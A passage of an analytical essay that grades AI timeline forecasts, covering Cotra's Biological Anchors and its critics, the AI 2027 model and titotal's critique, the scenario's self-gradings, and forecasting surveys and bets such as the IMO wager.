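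The years since 2020 have provided one weak test of the compute requirement. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 10^23, it reached about 10^29 by 2026. That is well above 10^27, the original median of the lifetime hypothesis, yet nobody has built transformative AI. This counts against the lifetime hypothesis, but Cotra gave it only a 5% weight. It hardly helps us choose between requirements of 10^33 and 10^38, because we would not expect transformative AI yet under either.

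Alexander tries to narrow the range with METR's results. He argues that a horizon of seconds can't be enough, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI (artificial general intelligence). This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with the length of its training examples, which is what the short-horizon hypothesis is about. Cotra allowed that a model might learn to plan over long periods without many long examples. If systems that learned mostly from short examples can now do long tasks, that is some evidence for the hypothesis.

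### Yudkowsky's and nostalgebraist's objections

Yudkowsky thought the method would fail whatever numbers went into it. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. We can graph the available computing power, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. His diagnosis was good, since Cotra's largest known error was about knowledge, and the computing power required at each level is still untested.

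He also objected to the comparison with biology. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that AI systems use energy quite differently from brains and will use computation differently too. This shows that the amount of a resource a brain uses isn't enough to establish how much AGI needs. The objection applies less to the rest of Cotra's formula, which takes the relation between parameters and training data from existing neural networks. But her F is still based on the brain, and nothing since 2020 has shown whether that was sensible.

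Yudkowsky then proposed a backtest of the assumption that better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years. The assumption has two implications that he plainly didn't believe. Developers should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with pre-2017 methods and about twice the computation. They should also have been able to play professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

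At the measured rate of threefold a year, the factors are 9 over two years and about 59,000 over ten, which are much easier to believe. His backtest therefore pointed to a real error in the rate, four years before Crox's report card. He also meant it as an objection to the structure. He says that in 2006 AI researchers had no standard way to turn far more computation into far better results. If so, even a factor of 59,000 might not have been enough, and a single yearly rate can't represent the discovery that changed this.

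Yudkowsky expected more discoveries of that kind, so he thought Cotra's median was too late. He argued that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before 2050. Alexander judges that deep learning is succeeding early and that no new paradigm has appeared. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count as one. That is debatable, because they use extra computation when they answer, and Epoch AI's backtest did best with a separate trend line for them. Nobody had said beforehand how big a change would have to be to count as a new paradigm.

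If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, Yudkowsky will deserve credit for saying that 2052 was too late. But an either/or claim is easier to get right than a numerical forecast, and he offered few numbers. *Biological Anchors* mentions a bet he made with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030, which he didn't mean entirely seriously. An early arrival also wouldn't show that Cotra's method was worthless, since it gives earlier dates when higher growth rates are used.

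Yudkowsky's weakest objection is Platt's law, which holds that people always forecast strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was indeed about thirty years after the date of her report. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that comparisons with past forecasts do little to undermine her work. The record supports this reply, since Moravec's first forecast was 22 years ahead and his second was 41.

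The same reply treats the framework as a tool for informing timelines. It can be used to set a rough upper bound, a date by which developers could afford even an inefficient method. The error about algorithms doesn't invalidate this use, because faster progress only brings the date forward. But arrival in either 2028 or 2045 would be compatible with a bound of 2052, so neither would do much to confirm the model behind the bound.

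Alexander also describes a different complaint from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue indefinitely. If it does, computation will eventually be cheap enough to meet any requirement. Alexander replies that the model is still useful given that assumption, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

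Nostalgebraist also mentioned briefly that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research. This turned out to be his best point. He was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, although he first focused on the wrong number.

According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values for core variables such as algorithmic progress. That is why the weak number distorted the forecast so much. In the twelve-factor example, changing only the algorithmic gain from 30% to 200% a year cuts the wait from 21.6 years to about 13. If Cotra had given the higher rate even a 25% chance, a date around 2033 would have had a 25% chance in that example.

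### Credit for the model's structure

Alexander thinks that correcting one or two parameters would have produced a forecast that still looked prescient six years later. That may be true, but he chose the correction after learning which number was wrong. Other corrections give the same date. Starting from 10^23 operations in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches a requirement of 4 × 10^28 in 2030, and growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches 2 × 10^33 in the same year. The measured growth rules out the first combination but doesn't confirm the requirement in the second.

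Cotra's 2022 revision shows how much the model's forecast can vary with its assumptions. She moved her median more than ten years earlier through several changes, which did not include simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky had already joked about the model's "tunable underdetermined parameters". A model that can produce 2040 or 2030 from several different sets of assumptions gets little support from producing either date.

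Two of the three inputs we can now grade were roughly right. If each had an even chance of being roughly right by luck, at least two would be right half the time, so we can't judge from the count alone how much the timelines were confirmed. We also have to ask how easily each input could have been wrong, and who else expected it to be right.

By that standard, the strongest success is the claim that AI would keep improving as developers spent much more on computation. Cotra published it in 2020, and the result is good evidence against the views that deep learning was about to stall or that companies wouldn't pay. She shares the credit with the researchers who had published scaling laws earlier that year. The result doesn't support the anchors, because someone who believed in scaling but rejected every comparison with brains, genomes and worms would have predicted the same boom.

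The link between computation and AI ability has some support, but trends over time can't establish it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that growth in computation drove METR's time-horizon trend from 2019 to 2025. Computation and time horizons both grew exponentially over those years, and any two steadily growing quantities will track each other closely, whether or not one causes the other.

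A slowdown in the growth of computation would be a much better test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which time horizons depend on computation and algorithms, and researchers need computation for the experiments that improve the algorithms. Slower growth in computation should therefore slow the growth of time horizons both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. If horizons kept doubling at the old rate for years afterwards, that would be strong evidence against the model. But the model assumes that AI can't improve its own software fast enough to make up for the missing computation, and a defender could drop that assumption after the forecast failed. She should therefore say before any slowdown how much of its effect she expects automated AI research to offset.

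## What did grading AI 2027 show about its timeline model?

The gradings of AI 2027 show that its scenario got the direction of AI progress right in its first sixteen months, though progress was somewhat slower than predicted. They are much weaker evidence about the accompanying timelines model, because most of the graded claims don't depend on it.

### Three forecasts in one release

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation that released AI 2027 in April 2025. The release contained three forecasts. The first was a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence later that year. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The second forecast was a quantitative model of when such a coder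 would arrive. For the third, the authors gave their own probabilities, based on the model and everything else they knew.

These forecasts had different dates. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that, with the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, its two methods gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they thought the coder could take much longer. If it arrives in 2029, their probabilities will have been about right even though the scenario's date was wrong.

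AI 2027's front page said that "previous forecasting successes" had informed the scenario. The best known is "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't check the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The 2021 scenario also had misses. Second Thoughts quotes one of AI 2027's authors acknowledging that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared, which seems to refer to that scenario.

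Kokotajlo published the 2021 essay before the events it describes, so it was a real prediction, and its success probably reflects some knowledge. But people remember the essay because it did well, and we don't know how many similar essays did badly. It also mostly extended existing trends. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, but then it describes AI rapidly improving itself, which the 2021 essay's record doesn't test. In the post announcing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says that he had meant to continue the earlier essay to AGI but "chickened out". The essay's success is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but it doesn't support a model that he and his colleagues built four years later.

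### How the model reached a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes two methods. The simpler one extrapolates METR's time horizons. It starts from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do with 80% success, and calculates how long the horizon will take to reach the length that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland put that length at 10 years of work and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. Lifland's figure was so high because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work. He guessed that a six-month horizon on real tasks would be enough and would correspond to about 10 years on METR's.

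They assumed that the next doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that growth would be superexponential, and 10% that it would slow down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the time for n doublings is:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Superexponential |
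|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two requirements for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80. With steady doubling, the higher one takes more than two years longer to meet, but with the superexponential curve it takes only eight months longer. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the disagreement about the requirement.

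The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they have released. In the model, progress also speeds up as AI begins to help with AI research. The program repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges the forecasters chose.

The second method, which the authors preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for abilities the benchmark doesn't test, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. In Lifland's central guesses, extending the time horizon takes 18 months and the other gaps add 24.5. For about 10 of those 24.5 months, the forecasters drew on measured trends, mainly the falling cost of AI. They relied more on judgement for the rest.

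### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long critique of the model and its code. titotal's main objection is to the superexponential curve. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite by then, however short it was at the start. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed 36 more doublings but reached Jurkovic's requirement only about 15 months later.

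AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they should take longer when AI is much less capable. Under the model's assumptions, doubling a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify shortening each doubling by 10%. With 5% the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and with 20% after 22.5. The original model treated the percentage as certain, although Lifland later gave it a range.

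AI 2027 gives two main reasons to expect superexponential growth. First, an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve must bend upwards before then. Second, long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year task already has most of the skills it needs for a two-year task. titotal doubts the second argument because AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

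Both of the authors' reasons concern whether the curve eventually bends, and they provide little evidence about how soon. Lifland later tried to estimate how quickly doublings get shorter by judging how much harder some are than others, without first working out what his answers implied. One comparison implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and another implied 30%. In the original model, the curve would reach infinity in 64 months at the first rate and 15 months at the second.

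titotal also objected to the use of RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but they had to guess the maximum score. When titotal let the data choose it, the fit implied that AI had almost reached the maximum already. And the simulation never used the fitted curve, because the forecasters entered their own dates instead. The authors replied that the fit had informed those dates, and agreed that they should have explained this more clearly. A reader who saw the chart could easily have thought that the data supported the result much more strongly than they did.

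### Running the model backwards

A model of how AI progress works should roughly reproduce past progress when run backwards. titotal ran AI 2027's timeline model backwards and found that its superexponential curve badly missed METR's past horizons once it included the effect of AI on research. The model also implied that AI had multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down.

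The cause was a coding error. Lifland's central estimates had AI multiplying research speed by 1.1 in early 2025 and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the program used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. He had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. Correcting this made the model's median date nine months later.

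The correction also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better. GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of about two seconds in 2020, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15 minutes in February 2025, a little under five years later. A rough calculation that ignores AI's effect on research gives 5.7 years for that increase on the superexponential curve and 3.3 years with a steady 4.5-month doubling.

The authors call this improved match largely luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. In one way that makes the match better evidence, since they didn't adjust the curve to get it. But they had already partly used the data, because they knew that METR's doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about three and a half and gave this as a reason for including a superexponential curve.

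Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, praised the critique but thought its demand for a match with past data was too strict in places. He thought titotal was judging the model almost by the standards of physics, although people have to make decisions about AI with whatever evidence they have. He agreed that the nanosecond example revealed a flaw, but thought it didn't matter for the starting point the team used. He also agreed that the model should have treated more of its inputs as uncertain.

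The coding error strongly supports titotal's side, because the authors admit that running the model backwards would have revealed it. But a good fit to past data is only weak evidence of which curve will continue. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted closely. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other has reached only a few months. Moss's later comparison of four curves had the same result.

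titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
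| METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The first two have now failed. In November 2026 METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours, even at 50% success. The second curve included the coding error, so its failure doesn't refute the corrected model. The other four differ by many years and are still possible.

### Can a weakly tested model inform decisions?

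titotal thinks people should want strong theory or a good match with data before they base life decisions on a model, and that this one had neither. He would prefer plans that work in many different futures.

AI Futures Project answers that everyone has to rely on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what AI will do to legal careers, even if she refuses to give a number. The group describes the choice as one between "vibes" and "vibes+modeling", and thinks the second is better. It compares its work to the war games that armies use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict the war exactly. Publishing the model also let critics find its mistakes, and the group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for doing so.

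This is a good defence of building and publishing the model, but a weaker reason to believe the date. Corrections prompted by the two critics, along with a few small improvements by the team, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. None of that change came from news about AI. The team calls such revisions normal in a young field, which may be true, but it also means readers should have put little weight on the original date.

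Both sides agree that the inputs depend heavily on judgement, and the authors have since added a disclaimer saying so. We should therefore trust the output about as much as we trust the forecasters, so their record matters.

### The gradings

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three.

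Individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. Most of the less numerical claims were on pace, but the team admits that some were easy, and one merely described how developers already trained their models. The race between American companies was closer than the scenario predicted.

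The total depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team published these higher figures too, but it had a sensible reason for choosing the category average, since most of the uncertainty in AI timelines is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

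*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, gave the scenario a somewhat better grade. It found that everything scheduled through August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, which is about 83% of the predicted pace over the first six months, although its author notes that these were the easiest claims to verify.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the team's estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. Their estimates ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and averages. But they had also dropped some of the predictions they graded: the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping these makes sense if the aim is to measure current progress, but it means that faster progress may not explain the whole rise.

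The worst miss was on a survey measure of public concern about AI. The team wonders whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. A grader should keep the original measure in the score even if another would have been better, because forecasters are unlikely to look for a better measure after a success. The scenario also expected China to have merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but it hadn't.

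Most of these results don't test the timelines model, which doesn't predict OpenAI's revenue or market value. The time horizon result does, but the grade depends on which curve counts as the team's prediction. In February, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team had published. That curve came from separate code with its own error. The team selected the central run later, from simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The published curve is the better one to treat as the prediction, because outsiders could see it in advance.

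Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who co-wrote the scenario, welcomed new METR results as apparent support for the team's faster curve before the curve's errors came to light. The team now says those results were only minor evidence, and mostly about the speed of doubling, not about whether growth is superexponential. This is right, since a steady four-month doubling would have predicted much the same results.

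The grades should also be compared with rival forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, but its record is still good evidence against views on which progress would soon fade.

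### The disputed gain from using AI

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, is the quantity that matters most for the rest of the scenario and the hardest to grade. In the scenario, AI progress takes off in 2027 because AI speeds up AI research. According to Second Thoughts, the February grading put uplift at only 17% of the predicted pace. Much of the 65% total came from benchmark scores and data centre construction.

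A simple average can hide such a result. Suppose, as an invented example, that four categories are at 80% of the predicted pace and uplift is at 17%. The mean is 67% and the median is 80%. If uplift were on pace, at 100%, the mean would be 84% and the median would still be 80%. The overall score is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research is speeding up.

The 17% is also very uncertain. It was low mainly because the team had reduced its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was roughly what it had originally estimated for the start. In one METR trial, programmers took longer when they could use AI. Another study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their own coding about fourfold.

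This uncertainty shifts the forecast from the team's August method by more than two years. The method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles every five months until AI makes coding about 20 times as fast. If the current uplift is 2, as Kokotajlo estimated, AI reaches that speed in spring 2028. If it is 1.04, the date is spring 2030, and if it is 4, the date is autumn 2027.

Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which by their reckoning is five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, estimates for this part of the scenario went from far behind to ahead. Some of that change is surely real, but the February and November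 estimates also used very different methods, and METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3.

### Later, then earlier

The team's forecasts first moved later and then earlier:

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
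| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder, so the last shift in the forecast is larger than the dates suggest. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, every author thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

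A good forecaster changes her mind whenever the evidence changes, even if that is often. A rough test can show whether she changes it too much. If her probabilities are right on average, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time she knows the answer, where p is her starting probability. If she starts at 50% and moves to 30% and then 60%, the squares add up to 0.13 so far, out of an expected 0.25, so moving back and forth is not suspicious in itself.

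Several of the team's changes look like good updating. In April 2026 the team shortened its estimate of the doubling time after METR measured new models and revised its tasks. The team explains each change, and its old forecasts remain available for anyone to grade. Others also saw the evidence from 2025 as a reason to expect later dates. That year, ryan_greenblatt lowered his odds of very early automation because progress hadn't been unusually fast.

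Other changes could protect the forecasts from failure. Also in April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) discloses the change, but nobody can measure the requirement, so it can be adjusted to fit almost any surprising result. In August the team also began to rely mainly on uplift and partly on revenue instead of only on time horizons. It had good reasons, but each switch makes it harder to tell which model the next result tests.

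Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Lifland wrote in August 2026 that he was glad he had set his original median two years later than the model's, because 2030 now seemed more accurate than December 2028. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would make the model's date the better one. Neither comparison tests the original forecasts, because each compares them with a newer forecast instead of with what happened.

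### What would have counted against the model?

The original ranges were so wide that hardly any arrival date would have refuted them. Lifland's 80% interval for the time-horizon method ran from 2025 to 2039. Suppose a critic put the chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 at 5%, and the model's probability was 55%. Arrival by then would favour the model by 11 to 1, but non-arrival would favour the critic by only about 2 to 1. The corrections lowered the model's probability to 30%, so non-arrival would now favour the critic by less than 1.4 to 1.

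The model's claims about intermediate steps are easier to test. In February 2026 the team said that a central run at the scenario's speed implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. METR's figure of 27 hours for public models was at 50% success, so their 80% horizon must be shorter. That leaves a gap of more than fourfold, or over two doublings, so the prediction looks wrong, although unreleased models may do better and METR's new tasks may not be fully comparable with the old ones.

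The gap seems to be larger on real work. Naam finds the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's research and 114 times as long as Google's. Lifland's high requirement allowed for METR's tasks being easier than real work, but only by a factor of about 20.

The August 2026 model failed a test in the opposite direction. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. This could be bad luck, since among ten independent predictions there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one 4% surprise. But the model's later predictions depend most on this speedup, and Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and discuss why.

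These two misses are a problem for the April 2025 model even if its date is right. In its time-horizon method, AI gets close to automating research by handling longer and longer tasks. If METR's estimates are correct, AI is speeding up research more than predicted in the scenario, while its time horizon is shorter than the model's forecast. An early superhuman coder would then vindicate the claim that 2027 was plausible, but not the account of how it would happen.

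The November forecast also goes beyond the evidence that prompted it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's report is about AI speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that superintelligence would quickly follow, because an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. METR's result is about as likely on their view as on the team's, so it gives us little reason to favor either view.

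## Does a good record on near-term questions support a forecast of transformative AI?

A good record on near-term questions supports a forecast of transformative AI only if people who disagree about transformative AI also gave different answers to those questions, and often they didn't. Successful near-term forecasts have been strong evidence against the view that progress would stop, but much weaker evidence against the view that transformative AI will take a long time.

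### A year of forecasts by 421 people

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of them expected AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
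|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
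| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median after it was about 10% too high, so the two errors roughly cancelled in the overall forecast.

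On Cybench, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Several thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. The forecasts for revenue were even worse. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only some of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

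Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, close to the expected 80%, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. So this group's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores deserve some trust, but its forecasts of AI's economic effects deserve less.

Epoch AI also compared the people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. So these results give almost no reason to prefer either group's date.

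A small difference wouldn't have helped much, even if it had been consistent. If each of the five benchmark results had been 1.1 times as probable on the early view as on the later one, five independent results would favour the early view by 1.1^5, or about 1.6 to 1. But scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, so the five results provide less evidence than that.

People can agree about benchmark progress and still have very different timelines if they disagree about what that progress means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for human-level AI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil can accept that benchmark progress is fast without accepting that it brings AI correspondingly close to replacing human workers.

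The survey's later group was also not very sceptical. About four-fifths of its members expected human-level AI in the 2030s. We can learn hardly anything from the comparison about people who expect it in 2080 or never, because few of them follow AI Digest.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a near-term question they disagreed on. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

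In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that they had succeeded. According to Willison (2025), each company's system scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing on the sixth. Christiano accepted that the event had happened. The likelihood ratios for the two possible outcomes were:

- gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour
- no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour

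So a reader who trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, at least on questions like this one. That is a small change for a result that took almost four years. Both men thought gold was unlikely. If the reader had equally trusted a third forecaster who said 50%, they should now favour that forecaster by about 3 to 1 over Yudkowsky and 6 to 1 over Christiano.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that if an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, another likelihood ratio of 2. Writing this down in advance was unusual, and it was useful because he couldn't easily decide afterwards that the result had never mattered.

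But he didn't think the bet tested the main disagreement, which was about how suddenly AI would become powerful. There was almost no trend in Olympiad results to extrapolate, companies had invested little in proving theorems by computer, and he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave another reason for caution in a comment on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He had at first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week because he had looked at old problems and medal thresholds, not because of any AI news. Yudkowsky had also picked out the claim he most disagreed with, and such a claim is more likely than most to be one where the other person made a mistake. The factor of two may therefore reflect how well each man had judged Olympiad problems, as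 well as how well he understood AI. Christiano didn't use this to excuse the whole error, and said that AI progress in maths had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

The result also depended on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated 25 or lower, and the one they failed was rated 50. Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one rated 40. A more typical contest has two hard problems instead of one, so the same systems might have missed gold or shown that they could do something new.

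Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. His forecast was successful, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the same outcome, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio between them.

### Luck and selection among forecasters

Under Christiano's terms for the bet, a company couldn't enter a hundred AI systems and report whichever one won gold. Readers need a similar rule for forecasters because, as Syrjänen notes, when many people guess, some will be right by luck. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten 50-50 questions, about one of them should get all ten right.

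Someone with a perfect record may still be a good forecaster. Suppose ten of the thousand are skilled and have an 80% chance of getting each question right. We should expect 1.07 perfect records from the skilled people and 0.97 from the guessers, so a person with a perfect record has about a 53% chance of being skilled. On ten more questions of the same kind, she should get between six and seven right on average.

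The fact that someone has a perfect record is much weaker evidence that anyone in the crowd has skill. At least one person will have a perfect record about 62% of the time if everyone is guessing and about 88% of the time if ten people are skilled, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

Choosing the forecasters before the year begins and publishing all their results removes much of this problem, because nobody can replace the unlucky ones later. The AI Digest survey comes close to this, since it scored everyone who took part. Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford came 14th, and both had strong earlier records, which makes luck a less likely explanation for their results. But one year with a few related questions is a short test, and a general tendency to predict fast progress would have helped on the Cybench, OSWorld and revenue questions.

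Scoring rules deal with vagueness and exaggeration. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

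She gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she says 100% to sound impressive, her expected score is 0.30, and if she says 50% to be safe, it is 0.25.

No scoring rule can make up for badly chosen questions. If everyone expects benchmark scores to rise, a forecaster can get an excellent score by predicting that they will, but this is no evidence about whether she is right that AI will replace most workers by 2030.

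### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

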